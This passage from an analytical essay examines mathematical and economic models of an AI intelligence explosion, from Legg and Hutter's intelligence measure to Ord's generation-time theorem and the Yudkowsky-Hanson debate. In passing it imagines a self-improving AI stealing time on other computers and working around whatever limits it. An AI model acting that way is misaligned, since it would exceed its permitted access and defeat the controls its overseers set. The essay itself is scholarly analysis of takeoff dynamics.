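Other writers of the period kept the word and tried to say what it meant. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute measure, because an IQ score only places someone relative to a population, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

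Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do only one thing. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn something in almost any environment.

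A score of this kind has a maximum, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. An agent can score a hundred times as high as people do only if people score less than a hundredth of the maximum. Hutter admits that, at face value, this limit makes an explosion impossible. But he says a tiny lead among agents close to the maximum might decide which survives, much as a split second decides a race. He doubts that humans are already near the maximum, though he can't rule it out.

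K also depends on the choice of programming language, or "reference machine". Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for capable agents, as long as the language was simple. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a practical test, which ranked some simple agents in the expected order. The test used only one reference machine and minor variants of it.

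Later theoretical results were much worse for the measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a perverse enough choice of language can give AIXI itself a score close to the minimum, or any computable strategy a score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but the score depends almost completely on the few that take less. The formula therefore can't supply the neutral scale that Chalmers's original argument needs, although not every comparison is arbitrary, since nobody has to choose a perverse language.

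Researchers also disagreed about whether the definition should include resources. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Muehlhauser and Salamon took the opposite view in their 2012 chapter. They thought an agent was acting more intelligently than another if it could achieve the same goals with far less computing time, so they divided what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses. Yudkowsky calls this idea "efficient cross-domain optimization", and the essay *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* proposes that phrase as a replacement for the word "intelligence".

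The choice of definition affects what counts as an intelligence explosion. A machine that acquires a thousand times more hardware and becomes ten times more capable is more intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition but less intelligent on Muehlhauser and Salamon's efficiency definition. A machine that does exactly what it did before with a hundredth of the resources is a hundred times more intelligent on the efficiency definition, though it can't solve any new problems. Some recent models use efficiency as a variable, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the level of technology still "has no natural units", although data can identify the ratios that determine whether growth explodes.

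Yudkowsky thinks a formal definition might be premature. He compares the situation to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If someone asks them what fire is, they should point to the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. If they answer that it is the release of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, they are already giving a theory of fire. Yudkowsky similarly describes intelligence as "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity from lights in the sky. He regards his own phrase about optimization as part of his theory, and perhaps the wrong tool for this question, since it doesn't correspond very directly to anything in the historical record. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* also argues for starting with loose definitions, and quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković's observation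 that mathematicians properly defined "number" only in the twentieth century.

Pointing to examples of intelligence keeps the question from being refuted by a choice of definition. The AI researcher Matt Mahoney had defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program, in the sense of K above, and this complexity can grow no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could invent powerful technologies without improving in that sense, so the theorem doesn't limit what matters. He seems right. But examples don't supply a quantity to measure, so anyone who wants to draw a curve of returns has to find one elsewhere. Yudkowsky suggests reasoning about forms of growth that relate more directly to things we can observe.

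### Faster minds, more minds

Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's article but complained that it "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. He wanted to know what an explosion would be like and whether anyone would notice it. In his 2012 paper, he imagines a society of software minds, perhaps copies of human ones, and works through what happens as its computing power grows.

If the extra power speeds up the whole virtual world, including the minds in it, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If the speed rises hyperbolically, they live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time. People outside would seem to them to get slower and slower, but not less intelligent.

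If only the minds speed up, they have longer to think about each thing they observe. This should improve their decisions, though limited information may restrict what anyone can work out. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind gets more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Greater speed can therefore produce something like greater intelligence, but it is unclear how much. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh later objected that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

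Extra computing power could also go entirely into new inhabitants. No individual then becomes much more intelligent, because each still has limited computing power. But a larger society may produce more inventions a year, and one could regard it as a single organism more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. Hutter finds it unclear whether this holds as the population grows without limit, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent when more individuals take part. If computing power stays fixed, he thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible even with better algorithms, though he gives little argument for this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls a similar case a software intelligence explosion.

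People outside the society might see even less than its inhabitants. If the society turned a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, outsiders could at first record its activity and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their equipment would be too slow to record it. The society would also have reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If the society instead turned more and more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter expects them to lose. He concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that if neither insiders nor outsiders notice an intelligence explosion, it is unclear in what sense one has happened.

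Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice. Some processes would probably keep running at the old speed, so the inhabitants would have something to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how fast they did it. Outsiders would probably miss most of the process but would be likely to see its effects. Chalmers's view seems stronger. Someone who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still see that it wins. Similarly, a society whose thoughts look like noise to outsiders could still send them a cure for a disease, and they could count such cures without agreeing on what intelligence is.

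## When does self-improvement die out, grow steadily or run away?

Chalmers's induction leaves open how much each round of improvement contributes to the next and how long a round takes. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago in 1942, to introduce both quantities.

### The Chicago reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and each of these may split another atom or escape. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the chain dies out. If k is 1.1, they lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and the number grows exponentially. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, and adding bricks raised k because a neutron then had more chances to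 hit an atom before escaping.

Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team suppressed the reaction with wooden rods covered in cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, and on 2 December they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off. A few neutrons always appear on their own, and when k is below 1 each starts a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, so raising k towards 1 gives a higher but still steady level. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. By then it had risen 16,000-fold, according to a later retelling, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*.

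At that point k was 1.0006, so the two-minute doubling took about 1,155 generations of about a tenth of a second each. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they come out as soon as the atom splits, and they take far less time than that. But about 0.6 per cent are delayed, because they come from fragments of the atom that break down later. Counting prompt neutrons alone, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the delayed ones. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, Yudkowsky writes, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times as fast for the same k, only because the generations are shorter.

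Fermi understood this beforehand and pulled the rod out only as far as was safe. Someone who had only extrapolated the graph, or added bricks to see what would happen, would have had no warning. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for returns on cognitive reinvestment and describes three cases. He says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

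If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out in an "intelligence fizzle". Most search problems grow exponentially and researchers find the easy discoveries first, so each gain in performance takes many times more work than the last. In Yudkowsky's scenario, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one, and people are cheaper to employ. Faster chips accomplish so little that new factories to make them aren't worth building.

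If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as clever people reinvested their discoveries, and on this view moving from brains to silicon changes nothing essential. Each AI would contribute a tiny share of all progress, and growth would shift gradually to a higher rate, perhaps to an economy that doubles every month or year.

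An "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above 1 for prompt reinvestment. People have never been able to use their discoveries to get larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. An AI could, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. It would start with improvements it can make quickly, such as rewriting its own software or buying or stealing time on other computers. Building a chip factory would be slower, like a delayed neutron in a reactor.

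Yudkowsky points out that the metaphor is imperfect because an AI might look for a way around whatever limits it, whereas bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out. He also warns that placing the three cases on a single spectrum combines several independent variables into one.

A more basic difficulty is that k has no defined unit for minds. Physicists can count neutrons, and each neutron does the same thing. The nearest equivalent of k for a series of machines is the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one before, and that ratio depends on the scale. The scores in the earlier table are 100, 200, 400 and 800, so each gain is twice the last and k is 2. On a logarithmic scale, all the gains are equal and k is 1. On the scale 1 − 100/score, the same machines get 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so each gain is half the last and k is 0.5. The same machines count as an explosion, a borderline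 case or a fizzle, depending on how one scores them.

### Logarithmic returns

Yudkowsky illustrates the fizzle with an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself and gets a return of log(w). If it adds the return to w and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three returns are 6.907755, 6.914639 and 6.914646. The second round adds less than 0.007 and the third about 0.000007. Each addition is about a thousandth of the one before, because an extra unit of work raises the logarithm by only about 1/1,000 when w is around 1,000. On this scale, k is about 0.001. Even with w = 10, the returns are 2.30, 2.51 and 2.53, and then hardly change.

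In this sequence, w is a single lump of work, but a machine that keeps working keeps adding to its total. Suppose its ability is the logarithm of all its work so far, and in each round it does an amount of work equal to its ability. Starting from a total of 1,000, it needs about 137 rounds to double the total, which raises its ability from 6.9 to 7.6. The next doubling takes about 250 rounds and raises its ability to 8.3. Its ability no longer has a ceiling, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion. "Logarithmic returns" could describe either version, so one has to write an equation to distinguish them.

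### Ability raised to a power

The usual equation makes the growth rate of ability A equal to A raised to some power p:

dA/dt = A^p

This is the equation from Sandberg's survey, with p in place of φ and the constant set to 1. If A starts at 1, dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives

A(t) = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p))

for every p except 1, where the solution is e^t. The table shows four cases.

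| p | A(t) | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 0.99 | At t = 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 11 | 99 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 36 | 18 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 22,026 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | – | 0.99 |

When p is 2, A becomes infinite at t = 1, and the solution has no meaning after that. Growth differs with p because each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the previous one. Each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last when p = 1/2, the same time when p = 1, and half as long when p = 2. In the last case, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

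In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled being surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a mathematical singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. He then found that any exponent p above 1 produces one. The singularity occurs at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 10 for p = 1.1 and t = 100 for p = 1.01. It comes later as p approaches 1, and at p = 1 it no longer occurs.

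An exponent below 1, even a negative one, slows growth without stopping it. Growth ends at a ceiling only if the growth rate falls to zero at some level of ability, and a simple power of A never falls to zero.

### Moore's law folded in on itself

One argument for an exponent above 1 starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky's version of the speed explosion applies the law loosely to computing speed, as people often do, with a doubling time of 18 months. Once the researchers are software running on the computers they design, the doublings take 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on. Since 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36, speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

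The continuous version shows where the exponent comes from. Let s be computing speed, starting at 1, and let y be the number of months of research that the researchers have experienced. Moore's law gives s = 2^(y/18). Researchers who run at speed s experience s months for every month on the calendar, so dy/dt = s. Combining the two gives

ds/dt = (ln 2/18) × s²

which is the power law with an exponent of 2. Speed now becomes infinite after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. The stepwise version takes ten months longer because its researchers have to wait until the end of each doubling to get any faster.

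Yudkowsky had described the general method in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post from his 2008 debate with Hanson. The method takes a curve of progress over time, y = F(t), and feeds the output back in, so that dy/dt = F(y). To test for a real feedback loop, Yudkowsky imagines giving someone an extra $10,000 and checking whether their rate of earning rises in the long run. It rises if they invest the money but not if they spend it.

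He thought chip design in 2008 failed the test. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, the next doubling might have taken seventeen months instead of eighteen. One commenter disagreed, arguing that engineers need powerful computers to simulate new designs. The imaginary researchers who run on their own chips pass easily, since chips six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times as fast in calendar time.

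Folding also carries over any obstacles in the original curve. If human researchers would be stuck for ten years, researchers running 64 times as fast would be stuck for about eight weeks. A folded curve also need not run away. For example, if speed rises as the square root of research time, folding makes it rise in a straight line, which is faster but still has no singularity. With such sublinear returns, the folded curve is slower than the original only while the software researchers run more slowly than people, although Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that it would be slower without stating that condition.

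He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it missed the interesting part, since its researchers get faster but no smarter. Hanson objected that it was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. Both criticisms seem right, but the example does show that feedback can change the shape of a growth curve as well as its steepness.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already reached an exponent of 2 by adding researchers rather than speeding them up. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. He assumed that

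dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and a is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Neither equation produces a singularity alone. With x fixed, the community grows in a straight line, and with c fixed, computing power per dollar grows exponentially. Together they give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² term makes c infinite at a finite date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes an economic growth model with the same property, in which means of production that could not cause a singularity separately can do so in combination.

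Solomonoff estimated that computing power equal to that of the whole human community would cost $100 million by about 2025. If spending ran at $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would come about eleven years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would have broken down by then, though he thought growth of at least a hundredfold very likely. He considered the most critical assumption to be that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Past declines had required a series of radically new technologies, and he admitted that he had only faith that more would be discovered.

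Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that whether growth runs away depends on the link between knowledge, W, and computer speed, V. If each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W, human researchers working at a steady pace produce Moore's law, and computers doing the research produce a singularity. Moravec called this link "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as W², which again produces a singularity.

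### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Under the power law, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, asks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) whether this is still true when dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of ability A.

To find out, he adds up the time the climb takes. At ability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

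t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite and f stays positive however large A gets, A becomes infinite at time t*. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at all times. For the power law with A₀ = 1, the integral is 1/(p − 1) when p is above 1 and infinite otherwise, which agrees with Moravec.

If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is still finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Starting from A = e, or about 2.7, ability reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and about 500 million at t = 3. It passes 10^100 at t = 5.4 and a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros at about t = 231. If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, A becomes infinite at t = 1 from the same starting point.

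Moravec's 2003 note contains nearly the same pair of equations. Ord found that Kurzweil, too, had preferred A log A, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this possible but fragile, since the form would no longer hold if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

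The integral also removes part of the problem of scale. If A grows at the rate A log A, then log A grows exponentially and log(log A) grows linearly. Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on which of these three scales is used, but whether it becomes infinite does not, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. Whether growth becomes infinite can depend on the scale if one scale has a maximum and the other does not, as in Hutter's chess example. In Ord's practical example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, but its success rate at those tasks has only reached 100 per cent.

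### Why generation time matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Real improvement comes in rounds, because a new model or chip can't help with its successor until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and accounting for it changes the result.

Suppose each round adds A² to ability A. In the continuous version, this rule makes ability infinite at t = 1. With separate rounds, ability starts at 1 and goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but ability is finite after every round. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date, whatever rule sets the size of the gains. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

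According to Ord's theorem, a singularity has exactly two requirements. The generation times, summed over infinitely many rounds, must have a finite total, and the gains in ability must have an infinite total. He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. The stepwise version of Moore's law meets this condition, since 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is finite. Generation times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … fail it, because their sum grows without limit.

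Neither requirement can compensate for the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the generation time of round n is 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity. In the second, the generation time is only slightly shorter, 1/n^1.01, and there is a singularity even though round n adds just 1/n to A.

Putting numbers into these examples shows that whether a process has a singularity can reveal little about how fast it grows in practice. If A starts at 1, the first process goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, after about two units of time, to a number with 620 digits. The second becomes infinite at about t = 101, but at t = 90, after more than 10^97 rounds, A has risen by only about 225. Anyone living through both would call the first the explosion. Ord warns that growth without a singularity can be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing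 the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as a better program for organising an AI's work, may take seconds, but others take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential while generation times fall, become exponential at a higher rate once they stop falling, and finally level off.

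Suppose, for example, that each generation is 50 per cent more able than the last. The first takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If this pattern continued without limit, ability would become infinite after exactly ten years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. This limit takes effect after a little over nine years, when ability has risen about 17,000-fold. From then on, ability grows at a steady rate of about 130-fold a year. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first nine years, before the limit took effect, would have predicted a singularity within another year.

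### How narrow is the middle path?

In *Hard Takeoff*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds back into itself should either flatten out or blow up. Only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would let it pass through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". The power law seems to support him, since growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. He also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff quantitatively, because real life is full of jumps and bottlenecks that feedback would amplify. A commenter asked how he could then know that the middle path was unlikely.

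The commenter had a point, and the equations strengthen it. The keyhole is narrow only if one considers what happens at infinity. A hundredfold rise in ability takes 5.8 units of time if p is 0.9, 4.6 if it is 1 and 3.7 if it is 1.1, which are not very different. The times for a millionfold rise differ more, at 30, 14 and 7.5. If generation times have a minimum, even an exponent above 1 does not lead to infinity, so growth that is faster than exponential but always finite becomes the normal case.

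The same closeness makes the curves hard to tell apart early on. After one unit of time, ability is 2.718 if p is 1 and 2.732 if p is 1.01, a difference of half a per cent, but only the second curve has a singularity. A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would increase about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. Whether a singularity occurs depends on f at every level of ability up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels machines have already reached. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

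Each curve follows mathematically from its assumptions. If ability increases at a rate proportional to its own square, with no minimum generation time, the result is a singularity, which a fixed generation time would rule out. But the equations are valid for every value of p, so they can't establish whether a machine that is twice as able would improve itself more than twice as fast. That depends on how quickly useful ideas become harder to find, which economists have tried to estimate from the history of research.

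## How did Yudkowsky propose to test rival growth curves, and why did Hanson object?

Nobody can measure how an AI's improvements build on one another before such an AI exists, so any estimate has to start from observed growth curves. Yudkowsky wanted to identify the causes of those curves and recalculate the curves for a world in which the causes had changed. Hanson preferred to rely on measured trends and on concepts that economists had already tried on other problems.

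### Kurzweil's graph

Yudkowsky introduces the problem with a question he asked Ray Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil had a graph of Moore's law on which a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, then became a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers past the point where minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of those minds. He seemed to suggest that chips would get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds got better at improving them. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may have changed his position since.

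Yudkowsky argues that the graph reflects both how hard each generation of chips is to make and how fast people solve the problems involved. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce their next generation of chips. Factories and experiments would slow them down, but the pace would stay exactly the same only if chips became much harder to improve just as these minds took over the work, a coincidence Yudkowsky considers unsupported.

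*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) objects that the engineers behind Moore's law were never constant. Their genes hardly changed over a century, but their education improved, and they worked with steadily better computers, software and networks. This is right, so the historical curve already includes some feedback from better machines. But that doesn't justify Kurzweil's prediction. If progress comes from people and machines together, replacing the people with something much faster should still change the pace. The objection only makes the size of that change harder to estimate.

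### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. In earlier data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern they called the Phillips curve. Suppose the records show 6 per cent unemployment in years with 2 per cent inflation, and 4 per cent unemployment in years with 5 per cent inflation. A government might conclude that it can lower unemployment by letting inflation rise to 5 per cent. This works at first, because workers and firms agreed on wages when they expected prices to rise by 2 per cent, so labour is now cheaper than either intended. Once they expect 5 per cent, they build it into wages, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent while inflation stays at 5 per cent.

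Something like this happened in the United States. The curve came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank gave that up to reduce unemployment, people changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas published his critique in 1976, as high inflation and high unemployment were appearing together. He argued that a relationship observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy. To predict the effect of a change, economists need a model with *microfoundations*, which describe the underlying causes of a curve in a way that lets economists work out how the curve changes when those causes change.

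Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to technology. All historical growth curves come from a period in which human brains stayed essentially the same, and an AI that improves its own thinking would end that period. He therefore wants models of what causes growth. For instance, a graph of chess programs' strength over time is less useful than a model of how strength depends on computing power and on the hours programmers spend improving the algorithms. Because that model includes the programmers, one can ask what would happen if they became faster or more capable.

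He also warns against picking whichever historical curve looks most like the future one expects. The curves he lists include exponential, linear and nearly flat ones. They are all true at once, so a good causal model should be compatible with all of them. He doesn't think a single law of growth lies behind them, or that the future will follow one of them chosen at random.

### Hanson's outside view

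Hanson distrusted forecasts based on causal reasoning, because a long chain of reasoning can go wrong at many steps. He recommended the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases rather than the details of the case at hand. Psychologists had found good evidence for it. In one experiment, people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so thinking about the details had made people more optimistic without making them finish sooner.

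Hanson took an outside view of machine intelligence by looking at earlier events that had permanently raised the growth rate. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a combination of three exponential curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. The table gives rounded doubling times from later accounts of this work.

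| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes the Industrial Revolution as an event worthy of the name "singularity". If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up 60-fold to 250-fold. Econlib (2008) quotes his conclusion that the world economy would then double in between a week and a month. But a 15-year doubling time divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. The shorter times make sense if one starts from six years, the doubling time that Hanson expects once the industrial economy has fully matured, according to *Phase Shifts*. Six years divided by 60 is 37 days, and divided by 250 it is about nine days.

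Hanson thought the world was perhaps already overdue for the next transition, and would be substantially overdue in a century. He based this bold forecast on two ratios. A commenter on his blog post *Testing My Growth Model* complains that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most of the people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that the table shows a trend but asks what rule of inference allows anyone to continue it. It points out that one would predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity by reasoning from what such bombs do.

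Yudkowsky complained that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different reference class, the set of past cases to compare with. Hanson compared machine intelligence with farming and industry, and Kurzweil compared it with the recent history of Moore's law. Someone in an online discussion grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true so far. One could equally well choose the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". He thought that two people who propose different causes can at least check them against evidence, but he didn't know what to do when two people simply preferred different reference classes.

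Another economist, writing for Econlib in 2013, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came along, would arrive gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence so seriously, because he thought observation was a better way to learn about the world than imagination. Hanson had made much the same criticism of Yudkowsky, accusing him of relying on imagination.

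Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well for this year's Christmas shopping, which closely resembles last year's, but he expects it to work less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. He also thinks Hanson's forecast is too exact for anyone to know. Hanson once calculated candidate doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, and remarked on their precision himself. Yudkowsky admits that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument, and that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. His objections therefore weaken Hanson's forecast but don't show that a causal model would do better.

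### How should anyone test a new concept?

Hanson replied that new mechanisms and theories are far too easy to invent. He thought people should test an abstraction on familiar cases, where they have plenty of data, before relying on it for unfamiliar ones. If someone proposed an account of how Newton and Einstein reached their great insights, Hanson would want to see whether it also explained ordinary ones. Economists had tested their concepts of innovation and growth in this way for decades. Yudkowsky's central concept was optimization power, the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, and it had no such record of testing.

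According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the dispute, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, Yudkowsky granted that Hanson's point was strong but thought economists had tested their models only on people with ordinary human brains. He argued that a model that ignores the brain's inner workings can't predict what happens when someone improves them. Hanson replied that he had no objection to analysing better brains, as long as the analysis used concepts with a good record. He added that every model is unrealistic in some way, so a flaw in the standard models was no reason to prefer an untested one.

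Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's concept against history. Humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a broadly similar factor, but Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans mattered far more than the other two. Yudkowsky answered that output and population are poor measures of optimization. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20 per cent better at hunting but uses 10 per cent more energy may replace the old kind. The land would then support fewer wolves, even though evolution had produced a better hunter.

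The wolf example is sound, but if growth in output doesn't count as evidence about optimization power, something else has to, or Hanson's objection still holds. Yudkowsky said he needed less evidence because he was making only rough predictions, such as that an AI's progress would not look smooth and gradual to people. This is reasonable for a claim about direction, but it does little to guard against the theory being wrong about direction too.

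### More minds or better minds?

The disagreement over method affected how each man pictured the future. Hanson based his picture on emulations, or ems, which anyone with enough computers could copy almost at once. He modelled such workers in a 1998 paper. A later version, *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), describes how computers at first complement human workers and raise their wages. As computers get cheaper, they replace the workers and wages fall. Growth increases dramatically because computer technology improves faster than technology in general.

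A comment on *Testing My Growth Model* quotes one version of the model, in which growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to about a year and a half. The results can be very sensitive to the assumptions. In another of Hanson's growth models, lowering one parameter from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, diminishing returns disappeared, and so did any steady rate of growth. Hanson's equations therefore contain a boundary between steady and runaway growth, much as the power law does at an exponent of 1.

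Hanson's models measure labour as a single quantity, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and the speed at which they think. Yudkowsky considered this a mistake, because a hundred people working for one year can't do everything that ten people can do in ten. Yudkowsky proposed a ranking of the returns from spending a fixed amount of computing power on minds in different ways:

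quantity < (size, speed) < quality

More minds of the same kind bring the least, larger or faster minds bring more, and better-designed minds bring the most.

Yudkowsky's case for speed is that some work has to happen in sequence. A fast processor can imitate several slow ones by taking turns, but several slow ones can't always imitate a fast one. On size, he argues that a computer split into ten parts that can exchange only limited information will never beat the original and will often do worse. Similarly, he thinks that having ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would probably be a loss. He also argues that no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human, though he attributes this mostly to the design of the human brain, not its size. Yudkowsky admits that his argument involves "considerable handwaving", and the ranking is much less certain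 than the examples. Humans differ from chimpanzees in size, design and culture all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

If the ranking is right, a model of the future that adds only human-level minds leaves out the most important investments. Yudkowsky concluded that Hanson must think the returns on those investments were low. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving these factors out of a formal model didn't mean he thought their effects negligible, since "it is usually impossible not to" neglect important factors. Yudkowsky agreed but thought these omissions produced a predictable bias, because faster, larger and better-designed minds would all increase growth.

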